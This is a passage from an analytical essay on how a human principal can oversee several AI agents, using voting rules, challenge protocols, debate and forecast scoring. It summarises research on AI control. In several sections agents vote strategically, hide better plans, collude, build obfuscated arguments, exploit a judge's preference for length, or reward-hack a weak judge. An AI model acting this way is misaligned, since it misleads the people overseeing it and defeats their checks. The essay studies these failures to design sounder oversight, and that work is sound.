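Using models from different companies does not solve the problem of correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Giving the agents different inputs looks more promising. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers to identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings. All three ran on the same model but received different inputs. Their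 majority was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of them alone. Copies of one model given the same input are the worst case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made up of copies of one small model.

### Why an agent with the right aims may not vote honestly

Condorcet assumed that each voter votes for whatever its own evidence supports. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that voting this way need not be a Nash equilibrium, even if all voters want the same result. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are evenly balanced, so a rational voter should ask what it would believe in that case.

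In a made-up example, three agents each test a plan that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. A test raises an alarm for 60 per cent of harmful plans and 10 per cent of harmless ones. The agents and the principal all want to be right as often as possible. An agent deciding alone should trust its test, because an alarm makes harm six times as likely as safety, and no alarm makes safety more than twice as likely as harm.

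Now suppose the human follows the majority and two of the three agents vote honestly. The third agent's vote matters only if exactly one of the other two has had an alarm. If its own test is silent, there is one alarm in three tests. The probability of this is 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288 for a harmful plan and 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243 for a harmless one, so harm is more likely. The third agent should therefore vote to reject, even though its own evidence favours the plan. The majority decides correctly 81 per cent of the time if all three agents vote honestly, and 82.5 per cent of the time if the third agent instead rejects every plan.

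The problem is the majority rule, which stops a plan only if there are two alarms, although one is reason enough to reject it. If the principal rejects any plan that sets off an alarm, honest voting gives the right decision 83.3 per cent of the time. No other use of the three tests could do better, so no agent has a reason to vote dishonestly. If the agents share her aim and she knows how reliable their evidence is, she can therefore restore honesty by choosing the rule that makes the best use of honest votes.

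### When any one agent can veto

If the default is to do nothing, letting any agent veto a plan is the same as requiring every agent to approve it. This rule seems cautious because a harmful plan passes only if every agent misses the danger. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) examines the same reasoning for juries, which in many courts must be unanimous to convict.

Suppose that a plan is equally likely to be good or harmful, that approving a harmful plan is as bad as blocking a good one, and that each of three agents has independent evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. An agent with unfavourable evidence can change the result with a veto only if the other two approve. If they are honest, they both have favourable evidence, so the plan is good with probability 0.7 and the agent should approve it.

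If all three always approved, though, the other agents' approval would mean nothing, and an agent with unfavourable evidence should object. The equilibrium in which they all follow the same strategy lies in between. Let *s* be the probability that an agent approves despite unfavourable evidence. It must be indifferent between approving and objecting, which requires

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*)² = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*)².

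The solution is *s* ≈ 0.31. With eleven agents, the exponent is 10 instead of 2, and *s* rises to 0.81 because ten approvals seem to outweigh one agent's doubts.

| Rule and behaviour | Harmful plans approved, 3 agents | Good plans blocked, 3 agents | Harmful plans approved, 11 agents | Good plans blocked, 11 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, honest votes | 21.6% | 21.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Veto, honest votes | 2.7% | 65.7% | Under 0.001% | 98.0% |
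| Veto, equilibrium votes | 14.1% | 49.9% | 20.5% | 47.8% |

Under a majority rule, honest voting is an equilibrium in this example, and adding agents reduces both errors. Under a veto, adding agents makes harmful plans pass more often, at a rate that approaches 23 per cent. Counting both errors, a panel with a veto is wrong 32 per cent of the time with three agents and 34 per cent with eleven. The principal would do better with one agent, which is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

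People do sometimes vote this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six, and many participants under the unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The groups' decisions fit the theory less well than the individual votes did. The model panels described above provide no evidence on this point because the models had no stake in the panel's decision, and a model asked for its opinion might just give it. Strategic voting seems more likely if a developer trains the agents together and rewards all of them when the panel is right, since that reward favours whatever voting pattern works best under the rule.

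*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds two features of real juries to such models, communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. Suppose that all three agents must also agree to reject a plan, and that a split vote sends it to three new agents. A single objection then leads to another vote instead of rejecting the plan, and honest voting is an equilibrium. Each type of error occurs in 0.027/(0.027 + 0.343), or 7.3 per cent, of cases, and a decision takes an average of 2.7 panels. But the new agents' errors must be independent, which is hard to arrange with language models. If agents with the same aim can communicate, they can pool their evidence before voting, and the voting rule hardly matters. Agents with other aims could use the same conversation to coordinate against the principal.

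### Agents with different aims and three or more options

Now suppose the agents have different preferences, and no agent's preferences depend on what the others have learned. Five agents vote on plans X, Y and Z. The plan with the most votes wins, and X wins ties. Two agents want X, two want Y, and the fifth prefers Z to Y and Y to X. If every agent votes for its favorite, X and Y tie, so X wins. The fifth agent does better by voting for Y, because Y then wins and it prefers Y to X.

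Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is hard to avoid with any rule based only on the agents' rankings. Their theorem covers rules that choose one option from the submitted rankings without using chance. Each agent ranks the options without ties and may hold any ranking. If at least three options can be chosen, and no agent can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one agent's favourite among the options that can be chosen always wins.

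The proof begins by assuming that no agent can ever gain by lying about its ranking. Suppose X wins, and one agent then moves X up its ranking and changes nothing else. X must still win. Suppose Y won instead. If the agent originally preferred Y to X, it would have gained by submitting the new ranking instead of the original. If it originally preferred X to Y, it still does, so it would gain by going back to the original ranking.

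Next, if every agent ranks Y first and X last, Y wins. If X then moves to the top of one agent's ranking after another, X wins by the end, so some agent's change switches the result. One can extend the first step with a third option to show that X wins whenever this agent ranks it first, even if everyone else ranks it last. For each option, some agent has this power. It must be the same agent every time, because if two agents had it over different options, each could rank its own option first and both options would have to win.

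With only two options, majority voting is safe from manipulation because there is no third option to bring in. An agent that wants a plan approved can only hurt its chances by voting against it. This is consistent with Austen-Smith and Banks because the voters in their model are unsure which option they want and would learn something from the others' votes.

The theorem is less of an obstacle for a principal with preferences of her own, because it concerns rules for satisfying the agents, and she is free to ignore what they want. If she always picks her own favourite, only one option can be chosen, and the agents have nothing to manipulate. But she needs their knowledge to find out which option is best for her. The disclosure and cheap-talk models, not this theorem, address whether they will tell her the facts.

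The theorem does apply if she uses the agents' rankings as a substitute for that knowledge. She then can't guarantee honest rankings unless she narrows the choice to two options or lets one agent decide. But the guarantee fails if even one agent could gain by lying in a single situation, so the theorem doesn't show that agents will lie often or that their lies will do her much harm. It also doesn't apply to rules that use chance or payments. If she draws an agent at random and adopts its favourite, for example, no agent gains by lying, though she may not like the result. A later section covers payments for accurate reports.

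### Options on a line and the median recommendation

The theorem allows agents to rank the options in any order, but some decisions rule out most rankings. Suppose the factory manager must choose how much to spend on an upgrade. Each agent has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Five agents want her to spend 20, 30, 45, 70 and 90 thousand pounds, and she announces that she will spend the median of their recommendations.

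If all five are honest, she spends 45. The agent that wants 70 can't raise spending by exaggerating, because even if it recommends 500, the middle recommendation is still 45. It can change the result only by recommending less than 45, which would move spending further from its ideal. Similarly, the agents that want less than 45 can change the result only by recommending more than 45, which would also move spending further from their ideals. The agent that wants 45 already has what it wants. So honesty is optimal for every agent, whatever the others do.

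If the human takes the average instead, an agent can gain by misreporting what it wants. The average is 51 if all five agents are honest, but the agent that wants 90 can recommend 285 and raise the average to exactly 90.

The median protects the manager against a minority of agents with extreme aims, but not against a bias that most agents share. If the right amount is 45 and three of the five agents want 20 more than that, the median is 65. She can reduce this risk by adding fixed votes of her own before she sees theirs. Two votes for 40 would lower the median in the original example from 45 to 40, and honesty would remain optimal for all five agents. She could also commit to the lowest recommendation, which would let any single agent hold spending down. That rule also makes honesty optimal for agents with fixed ideals, but it would set spending at 20 in the original example.

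In each case, the agents must know their ideal amounts. If an agent would change its ideal amount after learning what the others know, it again has a reason to consider what it would believe when its recommendation is decisive.

### Choosing between a majority and a veto

The table compares the two rules for three agents whose evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. The agents vote honestly and err independently, except where noted.

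| Agents | Majority: harmful approved | Majority: good blocked | Veto: harmful approved | Veto: good blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 21.6% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Shared evidence misleads them one time in five | 24.0% | 24.0% | 7.5% | 58.5% |
| One always approves | 51.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 51.0% |
| One always objects | 9.0% | 51.0% | 0% | 100% |

A veto limits the damage from an agent that wants harmful plans approved, since either of the other two can still block them. But an agent that always objects can stop every plan. An agent could also use its veto to bargain, withholding approval until the plan is changed to suit it. The principal could weaken this power by letting an objection trigger her own review instead of blocking the plan, as the next section discusses.

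She can also require more than a bare majority but less than unanimity. Suppose there are eleven honest agents and approving a harmful plan is four times as bad as blocking a good one. She should then approve a plan only if it is at least 80 per cent likely to be good. Each vote for the plan multiplies the odds that it is good by 7/3, and each vote against it divides them by 7/3. The plan is 70 per cent likely to be good after a six-to-five vote in favour and 93 per cent likely after a seven-to-four vote, so she should require seven approvals.

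Under this rule, 2.2 per cent of harmful plans pass and 21 per cent of good ones fail. Honest voting is an equilibrium if the agents weigh the two errors as the human does. If she instead let any one of these agents veto a plan, in equilibrium 1.8 per cent of harmful plans would pass, only slightly fewer, and 79 per cent of good ones would fail.

To set the number, the principal has to know how often the agents make each kind of error, and the two rates can be far apart. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models' verdicts on feedback about students' faulty programs with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback. The best rule the researchers found was to reject any feedback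 that at least four models objected to. It caught 30.9 per cent of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback.

About 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid. In a batch of 1,000 items, the four-vote rule would therefore reject about 23 of the 75 invalid items and 42 of the 925 valid ones. Most of the rejected items would be valid, and more than two thirds of the invalid ones would still pass. Jain and colleagues also needed the experts' verdicts to find out that four votes was the right threshold.

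## Can agents be rewarded for challenging each other's proposals?

An agent that loses nothing by vetoing plans may object to all of them. In the models below, an objection instead starts an argument that the principal settles. The objecting agent gains if she agrees with it and usually loses if she doesn't, so it has a reason to object only when it expects to persuade her.

### Objections as bets

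In *Handling errors with arguments*, Paul Christiano describes a protocol for controlling a robot. One AI agent, Alice, proposes an action. A second agent, Bob, can challenge it or let it pass. If Bob lets it pass, the robot carries out the action, Alice gets a reward of 1, and Bob gets 0. If Bob challenges it, the two agents argue in front of the human, who decides whether the action is close to the best available. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If Bob wins, the process starts again with a new proposal.

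Bob gets 1 for winning a challenge, −1 for losing one, and 0 for staying silent. If Bob expects to win with probability *w*, challenging earns *w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1 on average, so Bob challenges when *w* is above one half. Alice gets 1 unless it loses a challenge. If both agents can tell good proposals from bad ones and the human always judges correctly, backward induction shows that Alice makes only good proposals, because Bob would challenge any bad one. The human then has no challenges to judge.

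The protocol assumes that the agents care only about these payoffs. In the energy example, they also care about which plan is chosen, and agent A gets 4 from the software but only 1 from the insulation plan it hides. Suppose that B knows about the insulation and the factory manager adds Christiano's payoffs, multiplied by *r*, to what the agents get from the plan. B can then defeat the software by describing the insulation.

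If A proposes the insulation, it gets 1 + *r*. If it proposes the software and B stays silent, it gets 4 + *r*. If B challenges, A loses *r* and then proposes the insulation for 1 + *r*, for a total of 1. A therefore prefers to propose the insulation at once if the probability that B would challenge the software is above 3/(3 + *r*). This threshold is 3/4 when *r* is 1 and 1/4 when *r* is 9.

### Why the number of mistakes stays limited

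Christiano wants the protocol to work even when the agents sometimes fail. In a companion post, *Handling adversarial errors*, he points out that training data will always leave out some features of the situations an agent meets later. He therefore assumes only that each agent's total payoff is at most *R* less than the intended behaviour would have earned. This shortfall is the agent's regret.

Alice is meant to propose a nearly optimal action and defend it honestly, while Bob is meant to challenge every bad proposal and no others. Christiano assumes that Alice can always find and defend a good action, and that Bob can find a convincing argument against any bad one. If the agents are equally capable, the second assumption largely follows from the first, because Bob can propose and defend a better action. Christiano also assumes that the agents' payoffs add up to zero whenever they argue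 honestly.

Leaving dishonest arguments aside, a short count gives the result. Suppose Alice makes *T* proposals, of which *S* are bad, and Bob wins *W* challenges and loses *L*. Alice's total payoff is *T* − 2*W*, because each lost challenge gives it −1 instead of 1. The intended behaviour would have earned it *T*, so 2*W* is at most *R*. Bob earned *W* − *L* but could have earned *S*, so *S* − *W* + *L* is also at most *R*. Adding 2*W* to both sides gives

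*S* + *W* + *L* ≤ *R* + 2*W* ≤ 2*R*.

There are therefore at most 2*R* bad proposals and arbitrations combined. Christiano uses *R* = 20 as an illustration, so the limit would be 40, however many decisions the robot makes. His own proof shows only that each number is at most a constant times *R*, and doesn't calculate the constant.

The proof must also handle malicious arguments, which would lead the human to a wrong judgement or persuade her to reward both agents. A watchdog, Charlie, can challenge any statement as malicious, and another agent, Denise, can defend it. If they argue, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. If the human finds that Alice or Bob made a malicious statement, that agent loses the original argument. Christiano assumes that Charlie can expose malicious statements and Denise can defend innocent ones.

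The watchdogs are supposed to be less able to mislead the human, for example because they are less intelligent or can send her only short messages. They need watchdogs of their own, and so on down to agents simple enough for her to check herself. Christiano doesn't work through these further levels.

### Repeated challenges and their cost

A limited number of mistakes can still include a catastrophic one. Christiano addresses this by giving Bob *R* successive opportunities to challenge each proposal. If Bob lets a bad proposal through, he misses *R* chances to gain 1, which is the most regret he is allowed. With *R* + 1 opportunities, he could not miss even one bad proposal, provided that he never wins a challenge against a good one.

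To explain why this might work, Christiano imagines Bob as a weighted collection of agents, one of which responds each time. A regret of 20 means that at least 5 per cent of the collection behaves sensibly. The rest may be mistaken, or may be waiting for a chance to do harm. If the draws are independent, asking 20 times gives about a 64 per cent chance of reaching a sensible member, and asking 60 times gives about a 95 per cent chance. The collection therefore illustrates the idea but doesn't by itself guarantee that Bob will never miss a bad proposal.

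Repeated challenges save the human's time but use much more computing. If Bob thinks for about as long as Alice, each decision takes about *R* times as long as it would if Alice decided alone. With *R* = 1,000, Bob could think for only 1/100,000 as long as Alice at each opportunity to keep the extra time to 1 per cent. Christiano suggests Bob could ask Alice to justify its decision, or check every action for irreversible harm and examine only some in detail. He doubts these savings will be enough.

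Christiano's main doubt is about how large *R* is. For agents that learn by trial and error, regret generally grows in proportion to √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. If the robot makes *N* decisions and Bob has *R* opportunities at each, then *T* = *RN*. Setting *R* equal to √(*RN*) gives *R* = *N*, so the human might have to take part in every decision. The regret could be much smaller if there is a clear margin between the actions she wants and the ones she must prevent, but Christiano doesn't prove this, though he says the whole protocol depends on it.

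To keep its regret low, Bob also has to randomize its challenges to some extent. If Bob followed a fixed rule, an adversarial Alice could learn which bad proposals it lets through. Christiano expects the probability of a challenge to rise roughly in line with Bob's estimate of the chance that the challenge will win. The threshold of one half is Bob's best rule when it knows that chance, and randomizing protects it while it is still learning.

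### A group of helpful and malicious agents

Christiano's *Delegating to a mixed crowd* applies the same idea to ten agents, of which perhaps only one or two are helpful. Each starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on extra computing. Any agent can propose an action, claim that the human would approve of it, and estimate what she would pay for the work. Any other agent can challenge the proposal or the estimate. If no challenge succeeds, the proposer receives its payment. If a challenge succeeds, the action doesn't go ahead, and the proposer must compensate the challenger.

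The agents can also bet points on what the human would believe if she heard the whole argument, so that she can concentrate on the claims they disagree about most. Suppose a helpful agent has a 90 per cent chance of convincing her. If it bets 10 points at even odds, it gains 8 points on average, and the agent on the other side loses them. Helpful agents would gradually gain more influence. But if a malicious agent has the 90 per cent chance instead, the same bets reduce the helpful agent's budget.

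Christiano doesn't know whether the scheme would work. He guesses that it would if the arguments worked, but they might be very frequent and complicated, and the human has little time. The agents could propose improvements to the scheme, and a helpful agent that noticed a loophole could use its points to alert her. But if every agent cared only about collecting points, they would have a reason to collude, as the section after next discusses.

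### Debate before a human judge

Both schemes need a way for a person to settle arguments between agents that know more than she does. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both agents can give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

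In one example of debate, two agents advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument to a point she can check, instead of hearing every argument about both places. Each agent has a reason to choose the line most damaging to its opponent. Debate as a method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

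Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, to show how much such a judge could achieve. They replace the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program can solve the problems in the class P on its own, and those in NP if one agent gives it evidence to check. If two agents play perfectly and take a polynomial number of turns, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

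Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge asks her to divide the total between the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that count in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice had given the correct total, Bob would have had no error in it to challenge.

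This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and list several ways debate could fail with people. A judge may accept whatever fits her existing beliefs. Training might also produce cycles in which both agents become honest and forget how to detect lies, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Christiano's protocol has the same weakness, because Bob gets no practice at challenging proposals if Alice never makes a bad one.

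### A flaw that neither agent can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop debaters from changing the meaning of an earlier statement, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. This copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. But they found no remedy for arguments they call obfuscated. These have many steps, and both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

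A simplified example uses a large number that is the product of two primes. A standard test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still deny that it has any, by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range is empty. The honest debater knows that this is false, but would have to find a factor to say which range contains one.

Under Christiano's payoffs, such an argument can deter Bob from challenging a bad proposal. Suppose that exactly one of 100 steps is wrong and Bob can win only by naming it. A random guess wins 1 per cent of the time, so challenging earns −0.98 on average. Bob therefore stays silent despite being certain that the proposal is bad. Letting Bob win without naming the step would not solve the problem, because Bob could then make the same vague objection to a sound argument.

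Barnes and Christiano report that they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying. They conclude that debaters with limited computing power can reliably establish only what they have the resources to verify. The agents often cannot write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short calculation whose human-checkable version is far too long to produce.

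### Letting the challenger express doubt

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides a claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the challenger, only states how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a smaller claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that the human can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability was, but only if Alice predicted the direction of the error correctly.

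Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number has no factors, and divides the possible values of its smallest factor into ten ranges. Bob knows that one of the ranges contains the factor, but not which one. In ordinary debate, Bob would have a one-in-ten chance of picking the right range. Here, Bob can say that the main claim is false and that each range has a 90 per cent chance of not containing the factor. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so if it says that one of Bob's probabilities is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero.

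The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on sound arguments by giving their steps low probabilities. Honest arguments therefore need to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, switching each smaller claim between true and false with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10.

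The main theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the answers and has a stable argument with *d* levels of smaller claims, honesty earns it at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold Alice's average payoff to

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. Bob can do this even when Alice's arguments are unstable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims instead of accepting false ones. If Alice commits first and Bob responds, Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, provided stable arguments are almost always available.

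The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability in an earlier preprint, whose main theorem contained an error. The guarantee is still far from a training method. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the payoff for perfect honesty is only 1/256, so η must be much smaller. The bound on the size of Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each level. This factor is about a billion when *q* is 10. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find one.

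### Do judges decide better after hearing both sides?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time if the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent if the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose between two digits after a debate but among ten when the pixels were random.

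Later experiments used text. According to the literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that same year that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently help judges do better than answering directly. The early successes may therefore have come partly from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

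Carro and colleagues (October 2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. In the debate condition, they read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defending opposite claims. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single model that argued for one claim, whether or not it was true. The researchers ran similar tests with language models as judges. The table gives some of the results. The model judges' scores come from tests that gave them no false belief beforehand.

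| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group of people, votes weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people, the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant, but the falls for consultancy and Claude Sonnet 4 were not. Debate helped people correct false beliefs, but people judging alone still got only 57.6 per cent right, when guessing would have given 50. The final scores for debate and consultancy are less than 9 points apart, and with fewer than a hundred judges in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Across the people who judged debates alone or before a group discussion, accuracy was 61.3 per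 cent overall and 75 per cent among the most confident quarter or so.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic, which was not assigned an answer to defend, agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its solution without a critic. The judge was scored from 0 to 100, with equal weight given to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, though one of these gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic had no clear effect in the other two pairings.

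The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often noted the disagreement without checking the critic's claims. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a principal might get most of the benefit from one written objection. The conditions for success are still a hypothesis, though, because there were only five pairings.

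### What happens when agents train to win

The models in these 2026 text experiments followed instructions to argue but were not trained on the judge's decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did train a model on a judge's decisions. The same model learned to solve mathematics problems as Alice and to criticise the solutions as Bob. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes accepting the solution, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge didn't know the right answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

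Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. With Bob as a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the right answers gave 77.3 per cent, so adding Bob closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and training with the judge alone.

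The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which may also have prevented useful explanations. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict it.

Bob's payoffs may have contributed to this. Suppose a solution is right, and the judge would reject it 10 per cent of the time without criticism and 30 per cent of the time after an attack. Under the payoffs of Kenton and colleagues, attacking earns Bob an extra 0.2 on average. In Christiano's protocol, Bob would lose 0.4 on average by challenging, so it would stay silent. The penalty for losing discourages false objections as long as the judge upholds fewer than half of them, so it wouldn't have stopped a Bob that won almost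 every time.

### When the challenger stays silent

Bob may also leave a bad proposal unchallenged because the human is a poor judge. If she were as accurate as the individual judges in Carro and colleagues' debates, and equally accurate for good and bad proposals, Bob would win 57.6 per cent of his justified challenges and earn an average of 0.15 from each. If she upheld fewer than half of his justified challenges, Bob would do better to stay silent.

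She could raise Bob's reward for winning from 1 to 3, so that a 25 per cent chance of success would be enough to make a challenge worthwhile. But with the same accuracy she would uphold 42.4 per cent of unjustified challenges, so an unjustified challenge would earn Bob 0.7 on average. Bob would then challenge everything, and she would be back to judging every proposal. A higher reward therefore helps only if she is good at rejecting unjustified challenges. If Bob can support its challenges with facts she can check, as in the disclosure models, both of her error rates may fall.

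An agent may also stay silent because a challenge takes effort to prepare. If that effort lowers Bob's payoff by *c*, he gains from challenging only if his chance of winning exceeds (1 + *c*)/2, or 70 per cent when *c* is 0.4. In Barnes and Christiano's debates between humans, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to argue about next. This kept dishonest debaters from prolonging the debate indefinitely, but such a penalty can also deter an honest debater who is unsure where the error is.

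Often the main burden of challenging a proposal is searching for a fault, which an agent must do before knowing whether there is one. In the energy example with *r* = 1, suppose that checking whether A is hiding a better plan lowers B's payoff by 0.1, and that B always wins if A is hiding one. B gains from searching only if A proposes the software more than 10 per cent of the time. If A never proposed it, B would stop searching, and A would go back to the software. In equilibrium, A proposes the software 10 per cent of the time and B searches 75 per cent of the time, so the manager gets the worse plan in 2.5 per cent of cases.

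With *r* = 9, this falls to about 0.8 per cent. She could also insert faulty proposals of her own and reward B for finding them. If these made up slightly more than 10 per cent of all proposals, B would always gain by searching, even when *r* is 1 and A is honest, and A would have no reason to propose the software. The inserted faults would also keep B in practice.

None of these payments helps if Bob cannot see the fault. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both sides, so that neither can tell lies that the other is too weak to refute. But two copies of one model may miss the same faults, and as the previous section showed, models from different companies also share many errors. Repeated challenges don't solve this problem. Suppose neither model can see 40 per cent of faults, and each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding any other fault. Ten attempts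 would find 97 per cent of the faults the models can see but only 58 per cent of all faults, and no number of attempts could find more than 60 per cent.

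## How can agents be rewarded for forecasting the results of their proposals?

In the challenge and debate models, the principal had to judge arguments. She could instead ask the agents how likely each proposal is to succeed, take the one with the best forecast, and pay the agents according to what happens. This is difficult because she only sees the result of the action she takes.

### Scores that reward honesty

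A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if an agent can never expect to gain by misreporting its beliefs, and strictly proper if misreporting always lowers its expected payment. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that paying $5 for every forecast is proper but gives agents no reason to be accurate.

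The Brier score is strictly proper. For an event that either happens (1) or doesn't (0), the agent loses the square of the difference between its forecast *p* and the outcome. If the true probability is *q*, its expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the loss that even a perfect forecaster expects, because the event is uncertain. The second term is zero only if the forecast is honest. When the agent forecasts something it can't influence, such as tomorrow's weather, it can reduce only the second term.

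### Why proper scores fail when the forecast decides the action

Suppose an agent knows that action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1, and the principal takes whichever action has the higher forecast. If the agent reports honestly, she takes A, and the agent's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, she takes B, which lowers the agent's expected loss to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and her chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1. The false forecast for A doesn't add to the agent's loss because she never takes A, so the forecast is never tested.

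The agent prefers B only because B's result is easier to predict. If A succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the agent would forecast honestly. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem is general. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates their result as follows. If the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single agent leads her to the best action.

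In a market, agents can also gain by steering the human towards an action that others have misjudged. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999, with a separate prediction market for each action and all bets cancelled except those on the action taken. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade knows that solar's chance is 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind. The market pays her for improving on the previous forecast. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction.

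None of this happens if the action doesn't affect the event. Next year's electricity price will show whether a fixed or a variable tariff was cheaper, whichever one the factory manager picks. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) uses outcomes of this kind to score a recommendation even if the principal ignores it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast observable proxies for each action's consequences, so their scores no longer depend on her choice. For example, the manager could run a small trial of both plans and score forecasts of the trial results. She would then learn about the full plans only what she can infer from the trials.

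### Trying every action with some probability

If there is no such proxy, the principal can give every action some chance of being taken. Chen and colleagues show how to correct the scores for this by dividing each one by the probability of the action she took. Suppose she takes the action with the better forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other one 5 per cent of the time. An honest agent's expected loss is

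0.95 × (0.24/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.33.

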